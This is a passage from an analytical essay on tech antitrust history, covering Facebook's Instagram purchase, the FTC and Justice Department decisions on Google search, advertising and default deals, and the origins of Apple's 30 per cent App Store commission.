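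Finally, the same outcome might have come about another way. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate this with the growth of European law. The 1958 Treaty of Rome included a procedure for national courts to refer questions to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a steady flow of cases, which the court used to build its authority. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law overrode conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen count the procedure as a critical juncture but not the rulings. The court always had a motive to make these rulings and plenty of cases to make them in, so it might well have made them later if it hadn't made them then.

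Similarly, if a company had a lasting reason to raise a fee and could do so at any time, stopping one increase would probably only have delayed it.

### Facebook's purchase of Instagram

In April 2012 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app then less than two years old. The FTC and the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which reviewed mergers in Britain at the time, both examined the deal and allowed it.

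The outcome to explain is that, six years after the merger, one company held more than two thirds of the time British users spent on social networks. Argentesi and colleagues estimated that in 2018 Facebook had 58 per cent of that time and Instagram had 11 per cent, while Snapchat, the main challenger, had 18 per cent. They were working for the consultancy Lear, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the OFT's successor, had hired to re-examine past decisions on digital mergers.

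This case easily passes the authority test. Both agencies reviewed the deal, and the OFT formally cleared it on 14 August 2012.

The result of the instrument test is less clear. The FTC could have asked a court to stop the deal, and the OFT could have referred it for a longer investigation. To win, though, either would have had to show that an app which did not yet compete for advertising would become a serious rival to Facebook. There were also milder options, such as the OFT asking Facebook for a binding promise not to stop Instagram's users from posting their photos to rival networks. The OFT had considered whether Facebook might do this and concluded that it would be unprofitable. If that was right, Facebook would have lost little by making the promise.

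#### What the agencies knew

Argentesi and colleagues asked separately whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence that officials had or could reasonably have obtained, and what happened to the market afterwards. On the first question, they found that the OFT had the right evidence about Instagram's growth. It had considered whether Instagram might become a competitor, but dismissed the idea because Instagram did not look particularly well placed to compete in the short run. The OFT also treated photo apps as unattractive to advertisers, although the opinions it had collected were mixed and Instagram's users were unusually active.

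In their view, the biggest gap was that the OFT did not study how advertisers choose where to spend. Advertisers care about how many people a platform reaches, how well it can target them, and whether they can reach those people elsewhere. A merger that put two large audiences under one owner could therefore increase Facebook's power over advertisers even if users saw the two apps as very different.

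Facebook's executives were more worried than the OFT. In a post-trial filing (2025), the FTC quotes a message that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, sent on 5 April 2012, days before the deal. He justified a "really expensive" price by saying that Instagram was "pretty threatening". According to another record, the aim was to "neutralize a potential competitor". In a follow-up, which MyJoyOnline reproduces, Zuckerberg took back the suggestion that the purchase was meant to prevent competition. Months after the deal closed, he wrote that Facebook "had to buy" Instagram. That message is good evidence of motive, but it can't count in the knowledge test because he wrote it after the agencies had decided.

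Whether the FTC saw the earlier messages is in dispute. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that he thought the agency "had all these documents" and had voted unanimously not to challenge the deal, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Bought Instagram To Neutralize A Competitor, Emails Show*. The FTC later told the court that it had done only a limited review, at Facebook's request, and that Facebook had not provided relevant documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Withheld Information on Instagram, WhatsApp Deals, FTC Says*.

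The moment probably passes the knowledge test whether or not Facebook handed the messages over, because the agency either had them or had agreed to a narrow review when it could have asked for more. The price was also a strong clue, and it was available without any emails. Argentesi and colleagues suggest that an unusually high price should prompt a closer look, because it shows how much the buyer expects to gain, whether from efficiency or from less competition. Facebook paid $715 million (BNN Bloomberg, 2020) for an app that was not yet selling advertising.

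Still, an executive's fears don't reliably predict which companies will become serious rivals. The FTC itself argued that Facebook also feared WhatsApp and other messaging apps, which might have built social networks of their own. An official who read about all of Facebook's worries in 2012 would have seen several possible rivals rather than a single obvious one.

#### The lawsuit eight years later

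In December 2020, after its commissioners voted 3–2, the FTC sued Facebook, alleging that it had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had illegally protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook's *Lawsuits Filed by the FTC and the State Attorneys General* (2020) replied that the agency had stood by while the company invested billions of dollars in the two apps, and that no sale would ever be final now.

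Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta in 2021, allowed a revised one in 2022 and held a trial of more than six weeks in 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The law that the FTC relied on allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that on this reading, proof of a past monopoly would not have been enough.

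By then the apps had changed. The FTC defined the market as apps people use to keep up with friends, namely Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. But only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram, went on friends' content. Most of the rest went on short videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. The judge put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and found that Meta had no monopoly in it. He also rejected the FTC's more direct evidence, including high profits and a rising number of advertisements, because better technology and better-targeted advertising could explain both.

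The judge did not decide whether buying Instagram had harmed competition in 2012, because the absence of a current monopoly was enough to end the case. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether blocking the purchase would have mattered, but much better evidence about the legal tools available to the FTC. In 2012 the agency would have had to make a difficult forecast about a small app. By 2025 it had to prove a present monopoly in a market that had changed radically during the five years of litigation.

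The FTC appealed in January 2026. Its main argument is that the judge should have considered Meta's market position at the time the agency sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The District of Columbia and 28 states agree (MLex, *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC*, 2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) opposes the appeal and attributes the case to "regulator's remorse". The FTC was still pursuing the appeal in October 2026 (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

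#### Would a block have changed anything?

Subtracting Instagram's 11 per cent from the 2018 total would leave Facebook with 58 per cent, but this ignores the merger's other effects. Argentesi and colleagues credit Facebook with giving Instagram better infrastructure and experience in selling advertising, so an independent Instagram might have stayed smaller. It might also have grown into a full social network and taken users from Facebook. The verdict on the merger depends on which was more likely, and they could not establish that. If Instagram would have stayed smaller, the merger may even have helped Facebook compete with Twitter and Snapchat, whereas if it would have become a full social network, the merger eliminated a strong competitor. Either way, they thought the merger had brought real benefits to users and advertisers, which have to be weighed against any harm.

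Those who think a block would have mattered can point to the timing. The FTC's main *Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) describe the move from desktop computers to phones as a rare window in which Facebook was vulnerable, which amounts to calling it a critical juncture. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours stronger enforcement, argues that a company without monopoly power would have no reason to spend billions on young rivals, because plenty of other competitors would remain (quoted in MLex, *American Antitrust Institute backs US FTC's case against Meta on appeal*, 2026). This argument is persuasive about what Facebook believed, but a company can also pay a high price for a product that complements its own, and Zuckerberg told Congress that Instagram was both a competitor and a complement.

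Sceptics can point to messages from 2012, reported by BNN Bloomberg, in which the investor Matt Cohler predicted that Facebook would probably go into "destroy mode" against Instagram whether or not Instagram sold. If Facebook had not bought Instagram, another large company might have. Zuckerberg testified that Instagram's success looks obvious now but was "far from obvious" then. His testimony is self-serving, but it is consistent with the research on hindsight.

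Illustrative numbers again help show the size of the disagreement. The review lasted about four months, and the end of 2018 was about 76 months later, so both sides would put temporal leverage at 19. Suppose that, with the merger, the chance of one company holding two thirds of users' time was 0.9. Someone who thinks an independent Instagram would have been a serious competitor might put the chance without the merger at 0.4, for a score of 1.33. A sceptic might put it at 0.8, for a score of 0.27. Nothing in the published record rules out either estimate.

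So the moment passes on authority, probably passes on knowledge, and passes on instrument if a condition or a longer investigation counts as one. Its outcome should stay marked as uncertain. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, too late to have much effect on an outcome dated to that year, but a historian asking about Meta's power in 2025 would have to consider that a competitor emerged even though no one blocked the merger.

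### The other mergers that Lear re-examined

Argentesi and colleagues studied three other deals that the OFT had cleared, and what happened after Expedia bought Trivago. Most of the gaps they found were questions that officials had not asked.

| Deal | Cleared | Gap in the OFT's reasoning | What happened afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and The Book Depository, an online bookseller | October 2011 | The Book Depository also relied on Amazon's Marketplace to reach customers | Book prices stayed fairly stable |
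| Priceline and Kayak | May 2013 | Revenue understated Kayak's importance, because comparison sites earn less per booking than travel agencies | Kayak's results favoured Priceline's Booking.com, but Kayak was too small for this to shut out rivals |
| Google and Waze, a navigation app | November 2013 | Apple Maps was a weak check on Google, since it ran only on Apple devices; the OFT also did not ask how map apps make money | Waze gained users, and Google Maps remained the most used |

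For the bookseller, the researchers could use prices. They compared 7,014 titles, many of them obscure books on which The Book Depository had probably competed hardest, with a small set of bestsellers. If the merger had let Amazon charge more, prices should have risen faster in the large sample. Nine weeks after the decision, they had risen by 1.52 per cent in that sample and 3.13 per cent among the bestsellers. This is reassuring about prices, but nine weeks is short, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether the choice of books had narrowed.

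No such comparison was possible for Waze because the researchers had too little evidence to judge whether it would have grown on its own, found another buyer or failed. They concluded that the Instagram and Waze decisions may have been missed opportunities for challengers to emerge, but did not claim that consumers ended up worse off.

A weakness of the study is that the researchers knew how every case had turned out and did not have outsiders grade the evidence blind. They acknowledge that some of the gaps are visible only because people now understand digital markets better, and say the gaps do not make the decisions illegitimate.

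The study's recommendations are mainly about the instrument and knowledge tests. British officials normally looked two years ahead when judging whether a new competitor would emerge. The study suggests looking further ahead and, in some cases, using surprise inspections to find out what a young company was planning and whether the buyer saw it as a threat. But conclusive evidence of future growth will rarely exist, so an authority that wants to protect potential rivals has to accept more uncertainty. The study concedes that the authority may then fail to meet the standard of proof for blocking a merger.

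## Web search: the DoubleClick merger, the 2012 investigation and the late remedies

American officials examined Google's growth three times between 2007 and 2013 and took the company to court in 2020, so the history of web search is unusually well documented. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. His opinion found that Google handled 80 per cent of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020, when its share on phones was almost 95 per cent. Most of the growth therefore came before the best-known investigation, which began in 2011.

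### How search power compounds

A search company improves its results by recording which links users click. If people who type a certain query keep skipping the first three links and clicking the fourth, the company can move that link up for the next person, and better results attract more queries. Click data helps most with rare queries, which a small search engine may not receive often enough to learn from.

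Defaults bring in queries too, because many people keep whichever search engine came with their phone or browser. Advertisers pay for clicks, so more queries also bring in more revenue, and Google spends part of it to remain the default. A rival with a tenth of the queries has less data for improving its results and less money to bid for default placement. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on phones.

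Extra data probably helps less and less as it accumulates, so the process does not fully explain Google's lead. But the default contracts, which were part of that process, had expiry dates, and the two parties or a regulator could always change them.

Four moments stand out. For each, the table gives the results of the four tests and a grade for what people noticed, from 1 (nobody saw it) to 5 (the authority saw it and decided against acting).

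| Moment | Who could act | Authority | Instrument | Knowledge | Outcome | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default deals with browsers, 2003–2007 | US antitrust agencies | Passes | Fails | Doubtful | Uncertain | 3 |
| Purchase of DoubleClick, 2007 | FTC | Passes | Probably passes | Passes, narrowly | Plausible for advertising, fails for search | 5 |
| Advertising deal with Yahoo, 2008 | Justice Department | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly passes | Saw it and acted |
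| Default deals on phones, 2012–2013 | FTC | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Uncertain | 5 |

### The early default deals

Apple built a Google search box into its Safari browser in 2003, and Google was the default when Mozilla, a small non-profit, released Firefox 1.0 the following year. Google came to pay both a share of the advertising revenue, and Mozilla soon got nearly all its income from search deals. At the opening of the 2023 trial, the Justice Department's lawyer said that Apple had asked in 2007 to be free to offer its users a choice, and that Google had replied that there would be no revenue share without default placement.

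Apple and Mozilla could have held out for looser contracts, but they would have lost money, and neither had much reason to protect the search market for others. That was the job of the antitrust agencies, which had no good legal way to challenge the contracts. The research firm comScore estimated that Google had less than half of American searches in 2005, and a court would have been unlikely to condemn exclusive contracts signed by a company with that market share.

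In 2006 Google itself complained to the Justice Department about search defaults. Microsoft was about to release a new version of Internet Explorer with a search box set to its own engine, MSN, and the Google executive Marissa Mayer told *The New York Times* that this wasn't right. The department looked into the complaint and decided that users could change the setting easily enough.

The argument about defaults was public five years before the FTC opened its investigation of Google, but nobody in authority seems to have applied it to Google's own contracts. An official worried about defaults in 2006 had good reason to watch Microsoft, which had lost a monopoly case only a few years earlier and controlled the browser most people used.

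### DoubleClick

In April 2007 Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, which made software that websites used to choose which advertisement appeared in each space on a page. The FTC reviewed the deal for eight months and voted four to one on 20 December 2007 to close its investigation.

According to the majority's published statement, the two companies did not compete, since Google sold advertisements and DoubleClick supplied the tools for placing them. The commissioners thought it unlikely that Google could use DoubleClick to shut out other sellers of advertising, because websites could switch to other tools. They also said they had no legal power to impose privacy conditions unrelated to competition.

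Pamela Jones Harbour, the dissenting commissioner, objected to letting the deal through without conditions. Google had data on what people searched for, and DoubleClick had data on which websites they visited. She thought that combining the two, in a market where larger companies attract more business, could give the merged company a lead that no competitor would be able to close. The privacy group EPIC had also opposed the deal, according to its *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021).

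The FTC could have required Google to let websites use DoubleClick's software with any advertising exchange on equal terms. An exchange is an automated auction where websites offer ad space and advertisers bid for it. The agency had already imposed this kind of condition when AOL bought Time Warner, making the companies open their cable lines to rival internet providers.

The knowledge test is a closer call. Harbour set out the danger in writing before the vote, so the majority could consider her argument. But it was a forecast, and the evidence that websites could switch tools pointed the other way. The moment gets grade 5 because the issue came up for a decision and four commissioners judged the danger too unlikely to act on.

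Harbour turned out to be right about a good deal. In 2016 Google dropped its promise to keep DoubleClick's browsing records separate from information that identified people. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in advertising tools. Google had required websites to use its ad-placing software, DFP, if they wanted full access to its exchange, AdX. Both products grew out of DoubleClick. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) quotes Brinkema's finding that websites used DFP "not because they viewed it as a superior product" but because of Google's control over AdX. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

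Blocking the deal might not have prevented this, because Google was already building its own ad-placing software and could have tied that to an exchange instead. A different owner might also have failed with DoubleClick. Microsoft, which had been interested in buying it, paid about $6 billion for a competing company in 2007 and wrote off nearly all of that five years later. A condition requiring equal access looks more promising than a block, because it would have forbidden the conduct that Brinkema later condemned. Neither would have had much effect on Google's lead in search, which had other causes.

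### The Yahoo deal

In June 2008 Yahoo, then the second-largest search engine in the United States, agreed to show advertisements sold by Google beside some of its search results. Large advertisers objected. The Justice Department concluded that the two companies together would have at least 90 per cent of the market for search advertising, and that Yahoo would have less reason to improve its own advertising system. It told the companies that it would sue, and Google abandoned the deal on 5 November.

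Here an authority acted in time, at almost no cost and without a trial, but the effect was disappointingly small. Nine months later, Yahoo agreed to let Microsoft's new search engine, Bing, supply its results. Yahoo's queries therefore strengthened a competitor rather than Google, which was the better outcome, but the number of large American search engines still fell from three to two, and Google's share kept rising.

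The case also makes it harder to argue that officials overlooked search or were powerless against Google. They stopped a deal between two direct competitors, which is the kind of threat competition law deals with best. Neither DoubleClick nor the phone makers who later sold Google the default search position on their devices were direct competitors, so the usual test of whether two rivals would stop competing gave officials little warning.

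### The 2012 memos

The FTC investigated Google's search business in 2011 and 2012 and closed the case in January 2013. Outsiders knew little about the advice the commissioners had received until 2015, when the agency accidentally gave *The Wall Street Journal* every second page of a 169-page memo by its lawyers, dated 8 August 2012. Politico published 312 pages of internal papers in March 2021, including memos by the agency's economists, so both sides' arguments are now public.

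The lawyers, in the Bureau of Competition, had looked at five kinds of conduct and wanted to sue over four.

| Conduct | Lawyers' advice | What the FTC did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring Google's own services in search results | Do not sue | Closed the case unanimously |
| Copying reviews and other content from specialised sites | Sue | Accepted a promise to let sites opt out |
| Limiting software that manages advertising on several search engines | Sue | Accepted a promise to drop the limits |
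| Exclusive contracts to supply search and advertising to other websites | Sue | Took no action |
| Exclusive default deals with Apple and phone carriers | Sue | Took no action |

The complaint that Google favoured its own services got most of the publicity, but the lawyers did not recommend suing over it. They considered it a close call. Courts are reluctant to second-guess product design, Google had strong efficiency arguments, and users got some benefit from the changes.

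Google kept its limits on advertising software for more than four years after a public warning about them. Many advertisers wanted to copy their campaigns from Google to Yahoo or Microsoft, but Google's contract terms prohibited software that did it for them. Edelman (2015), who consults for companies that compete with Google, writes in *Beyond the FTC Memorandum* that he raised this with Congress in July 2008. Internal emails cited in the lawyers' memo support his account. In them, a Google product director proposed dropping the limits and predicted a "significant boost" to competitors. The company's leaders kept the limits, and Google removed them only in 2013, as part of its promises to the FTC. By then its market share had been above 80 per cent for about four years.

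#### The argument about phones

In a supplementary memo, the lawyers objected to the default deals on phones. Their objection depended on how important phones would become. According to Google's own documents, the share of searches made on mobile devices rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent during 2011, and both Google and Microsoft expected mobile to overtake desktop soon. The lawyers therefore thought the contracts would secure the mobile search market for Google while that market was still small.

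The economists in the Bureau of Economics put mobile at about 8 per cent of the market. They acknowledged that it was growing quickly but considered it unimportant because it accounted for a small share of searches and an even smaller share of advertising revenue. They also expected competition among phones, from BlackBerry and Windows as well as Apple. But since the investigation began, BlackBerry's market share had fallen from about 14 to about 6 per cent, and Windows's from about 6 to about 4 per cent.

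The economists wrote that changing a default took "a few taps" and called these "trivial switching costs". They pointed out that Google's contracts did not stop anyone from using another search engine. This is true, but the lawyers were worried about whether users would actually switch.

Two more senior officials then weighed the memos and sided with the economists, one strongly and the other moderately. One of them praised both teams and called the case "close in the four areas" where the lawyers wanted to sue. The two teams' figures for mobile differed by a factor of two, but the published papers contain no sign that anyone tried to settle whether it was a minor market or the next major one. One of the senior officials suggested finding out how much Google paid for its defaults, but nothing in the papers indicates that anyone did.

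The commissioners did not sue over the phone deals. According to EPIC, they rejected the lawyers' advice because they thought mobile was only a small part of search. In 2015, Google announced that people in the United States were searching more on mobile devices than on computers.

#### The defence of the decision

When the papers came out, Lipscomb (2021), in *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, replied for Google that every part of the agency that reviewed the case had advised against suing over the design of Google's search engine. This is accurate but omits the four areas where the lawyers did want to sue. Her quotations from the lawyers on the phone deals are more useful. They had written that Google's partners had "no interest in being released from their current contracts", and that Apple described Google as its customers' overwhelming preference. They had also warned the commissioners that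 the case carried many substantial risks and that Google could describe the long-run harm as speculative.

Manne and Auer (2021) give a fuller defence in *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation*. They argue that wrong predictions are normal in fast-moving markets, and that it is unfair to fault the economists for their errors when the lawyers made errors too. For example, the lawyers wrote that 92 per cent of visitors to the review site Yelp came from Google, but this left out Yelp's own app, which accounted for 40 per cent of its searches in 2012. If nearly everyone was guessing badly, Manne and Auer say, that is a sign of real uncertainty, which is a reason not to intervene.

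Their point about unfair blame is a good one, since anyone reading the memos now knows which team was right about phones. But the Yelp figure also counts against the economists. If 40 per cent of the searches on a well-known site came from a phone app, mobile was already important in 2012. The lawyers took their figures from Google's records, which the FTC had before the vote.

Manne and Auer also defend the payments. They argue that search companies bid for the default, and a phone maker can use the money to lower its prices. Competition for the default can be as intense as competition for each user, and a phone maker that chose a bad search engine would lose sales. This argument is strongest when several companies can afford to bid. By 2012 Microsoft was losing about $2 billion a year on Bing, and it had less revenue per search than Google to share with a partner.

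Ken Heyer, one of the FTC's economists, doubted that there was a remedy "both appropriate and effective", because anything strong enough to work might do more damage than the conduct itself. He seems to have been writing mainly about Google's treatment of specialised search sites, where a remedy might have required officials to supervise the ranking of results. An order against exclusive default contracts would have been much easier to write.

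This moment therefore meets the tests for authority and knowledge. The FTC probably also had a legal instrument, because it could sue over exclusive contracts and the Justice Department later won a case about them, although the FTC's own lawyers warned that it might lose. The grade is 5. The commissioners voted not to act on a written warning from their own staff that these contracts would help to entrench a monopoly.

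### What Europe's attempt suggests about the outcome

The European Commission later brought several of the cases that the FTC did not, which gives partial evidence of whether an FTC lawsuit in 2013 would have changed anything. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, €4.34 billion in 2018 for the conditions it placed on phone makers using Android, and €1.49 billion in 2019 for exclusive advertising contracts with websites. In September 2025 it fined Google another €2.95 billion over advertising technology.

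The legal results were mixed. The EU's highest court upheld the shopping decision in 2024. The General Court, the court below it, largely agreed with the Commission on Android in 2022 but rejected its finding about payments to phone makers for installing only Google's search. In 2024 it also annulled the decision on contracts with websites. Two of the complaints closest to those of the FTC's lawyers therefore failed at least partly in Europe, which suggests that the lawyers were right to warn of risks.

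The remedies did not change the market much either. After the Android decision, Google began asking new Android users in Europe to pick a search engine. It first auctioned places on the list to rivals, then made them free in 2021 after complaints. Manne and Auer cite these disappointing results as evidence that Google's position may owe little to unlawful conduct. Another explanation is that the remedies came too late. By 2020 Google had gained eight more years of data and brand loyalty since 2012, so most people offered a choice would pick Google. A choice screen in 2013 would have reached phone users whose search habits were less settled, though it might still have made only a modest difference.

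Mozilla switched Firefox's default search engine in the United States to Yahoo in 2014, and many users changed it back to Google. Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017. People who chose Firefox may be more willing than most to change a setting, but the episode suggests that being the default doesn't guarantee that users will stay with a search engine. It therefore remains uncertain whether a different decision in the 2012 investigation would have changed the outcome.

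### The price of a default

The change after 2013 is clearer in Google's payments. A press report that year put its payment to Apple at about $1 billion a year, and papers from an unrelated lawsuit later confirmed that figure for 2014. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for defaults. Mehta's opinion gives that sum as the total for all of Google's partners, including phone makers, carriers and browser companies, though some accounts say it all went to Apple. Laptop Mag's *$26.3 Billion* (2024) cites a *New York Times* report that Apple received around $18 billion of it. Google's payment to Apple for 2022 was estimated at $20 billion.

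The payment to Apple grew about eighteenfold in seven years, or roughly 50 per cent a year. The total for 2021 was nearly as large as YouTube's advertising revenue of $28.8 billion.

Not all of the increase is harm caused by the FTC's inaction. The payments are a share of advertising revenue, so they rise when people search more or when advertisers pay more per click. Part of the money may also have reached phone buyers through lower prices. Google also made the payments to discourage Apple from building its own search engine.

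The payments are much better evidence against the claim that switching costs were trivial. A company does not pay $1 billion a year for a setting that most customers would change back in a few taps. Mehta cited Google's own 2020 estimate that it would lose between 60 and 80 per cent of its searches on Apple's phones if it lost the default there. An official in 2012 could not have seen that estimate, but could have asked Google or Apple how much Google was paying.

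The payments also give a rough idea of the reversal cost. A remedy that ended them would have cost Apple about $1 billion a year in 2013 and about $20 billion a year by 2022. By then, smaller partners had built their whole budgets on the money. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that losing it could put Firefox out of business.

### The remedies of 2025

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over its default contracts in October 2020, almost eight years after the FTC had closed its case. They won in August 2024. In the remedies phase, the judge had to decide how much of the arrangement he could still undo.

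On 2 September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and AI products. Google may still pay to be the default, but it cannot make the payments conditional on keeping that position for more than a year. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements. The judgment lasts six years, according to the ruling in Picker (2025), *Antitrust Fall 2025*. The government had asked for far more, including the sale of Chrome and, if other measures failed, of Android. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) notes that the judge refused both.

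He also refused to ban the payments. Ending them would do "substantial—in some cases, crippling" harm to the companies that received them, he wrote, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Google Dodges Breakup in Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine*. The partners' dependence on Google's money had become a reason to let the payments continue. This is the pattern Collingridge described, and here the payments themselves had created part of the harm that ending them would cause.

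Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies do not meaningfully address the payments at the centre of the case. Vaheesan, another critic, points out that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the payments, which is surely true but does not address Mozilla's situation. Mehta did write that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover, as Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports.

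#### The reach to generative AI

Between the trial and the ruling on remedies, chatbots had become a serious alternative to search. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids courtordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes this as evidence that competition had revived without a break-up. Mehta agreed that AI threatened Google, but he also concluded that if chatbots were the next way of finding information, Google might use its power over search to win that market too. The ban on exclusive deals therefore covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*).

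The two sides then argued over what counted as an AI product. The government proposed anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrower definitions. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose a definition covering products one of whose main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. It also listed OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble qualifying for the shared data, provided they renew their certification each year.

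This is the only part of the case in which a court acted on a market that was still taking shape. Mehta did not have to prove that Google would dominate AI, because he had already found that it had broken the law in search, and American courts tend to resolve doubts about remedies against a company that has broken the law. The FTC had no such finding when it faced a similar choice about phones in 2012.

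### The advertising ruling and the appeals

In the advertising case, the government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and later DFP. She refused in an opinion made public in September 2026, and instead ordered Google to open its advertising tools to competitors. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the third failure in three attempts by American agencies to break up a large technology company, after the search case and the FTC's case against Meta. Google now has to follow access rules somewhat like those the FTC could have attached to the DoubleClick merger when it voted nearly nineteen years earlier. In the meantime, websites paid Google's fees and competing tools lost the chance to grow.

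Both sides have appealed the search case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google wants the court to throw out the finding that it broke the law, and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the court to uphold that finding but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

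The parties are still fighting over the existing remedies. Google has told Mehta's court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond his order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports. But the Justice Department and Google agree that the appeal is urgent, and they jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear it as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even if the court keeps to that date, its ruling will probably come more than fourteen years after the FTC's lawyers first recommended suing over the phone contracts.

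## App stores: how a 30% commission became a lasting rule

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and took 30 per cent of what customers paid for an app. In 2020 it was still charging most large developers that rate. By then the American store had grown from 452 third-party apps to about two million, and its operating margin was above 75 per cent. A fee that lasts this long is a sign of infrastructural power. Apple made most of the main decisions here, whereas antitrust agencies made them in search. Apple's executives were usually thinking about security, convenience or price.

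Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, and especially from the *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers detailed the store's history.

### Four rules, added separately

Four rules protect the commission. iPhones run only apps whose developers have a certificate from Apple, and the developer's contract forbids selling those apps to the public outside the App Store. Apple reviews every app before it goes on sale. Apps that sell digital goods must use Apple's payment system, which deducts the commission before paying the developer. Until courts and regulators intervened, developers could not tell users in the app that the same thing cost less on a website.

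| Rule | Introduced | Reason Apple gave | Effect on the commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One route for installing apps | 2008 | Keeping out malware and keeping the phone reliable | Developers had no other way to put an app on an iPhone |
| Review of every app | 2008, with published guidelines from 2010 | Safety, privacy and quality | Apple could reject apps that avoided its payment system |
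| Apple's payment system | 2009, extended to subscriptions in 2011 | One safe, convenient way to pay | Apple collected its share automatically |
| Ban on pointing users elsewhere | 2011 for links to outside subscriptions | Apple had brought the customer | Users rarely learned of cheaper prices |

The commission never applied to every developer. Apple takes nothing from sales of physical goods, such as takeaway meals, and a developer whose app is entirely free pays only $99 a year. In fiscal year 2019, 83 per cent of apps with at least one download were free, so most developers had no commission to object to.

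The next table applies the four tests and the grades of notice to the main moments.

| Moment | Who could act | Authority | Instrument | Knowledge | Outcome | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch terms, 2008 | Apple | Passes | Passes | Doubtful | Uncertain | 3 |
| In-app purchase, 2009 | Apple | Passes | Passes | Doubtful | Plausible | 1, provisionally |
| Subscription rules, February 2011 | US antitrust agencies | Passes | Doubtful | Passes | Plausible | 4 or 5 |
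| Schiller's email, July 2011 | Apple | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes for the fee, fails for control | 5 for the fee |
| *Apple v. Pepper*, 2011–2019 | Federal courts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | 3 |
| Small-developer rate, 2020 | Apple | Passes | Passes | Passes | Small effect | Saw it and acted |

### The launch terms

Apple's first concern was making the iPhone work as a phone. Within months of its release in 2007, developers were breaking its software locks to install their own programs, which exposed users to malware. Apple decided to let outsiders write apps officially. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, said he wanted the iPhone to be as dependable as an iPod and able to run other people's software like a PC.

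Apple could have gotten this without a single store. Before the launch, it considered signing apps, which means marking their code as coming from an approved developer, and then letting developers distribute them however they liked. In an internal document, Apple called the choice between that approach and a single store "a policy decision".

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Apple had arrived at its 30 per cent rate "almost by accident". Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, testified that the rate matched what other software stores charged, including Steam, which sells PC games. Eddy Cue, who set the price with Steve Jobs, compared it with boxed software, which cost 40 to 50 per cent to distribute, so 30 per cent looked generous. Neither executive worked out what the store would cost to run.

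Apple could not have known in 2008 how big the store would become, so it is doubtful that this case passes the knowledge test. But the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had already warned that April about the danger of letting a manufacturer decide what software people could run. *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* used the iPhone as its opening example.

### In-app purchase and subscriptions

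In 2009 Apple began letting developers sell things inside apps that customers had already installed, and it took 30 per cent of those sales too. Gonzalez Rogers did not consider this a price rise, because it came with a new feature. The commission on these sales came to matter more than the charge for downloads. Game companies began giving their games away and selling extra levels or costumes inside them. By 2016 games accounted for 81 per cent of the store's billings but only about a third of its downloads.

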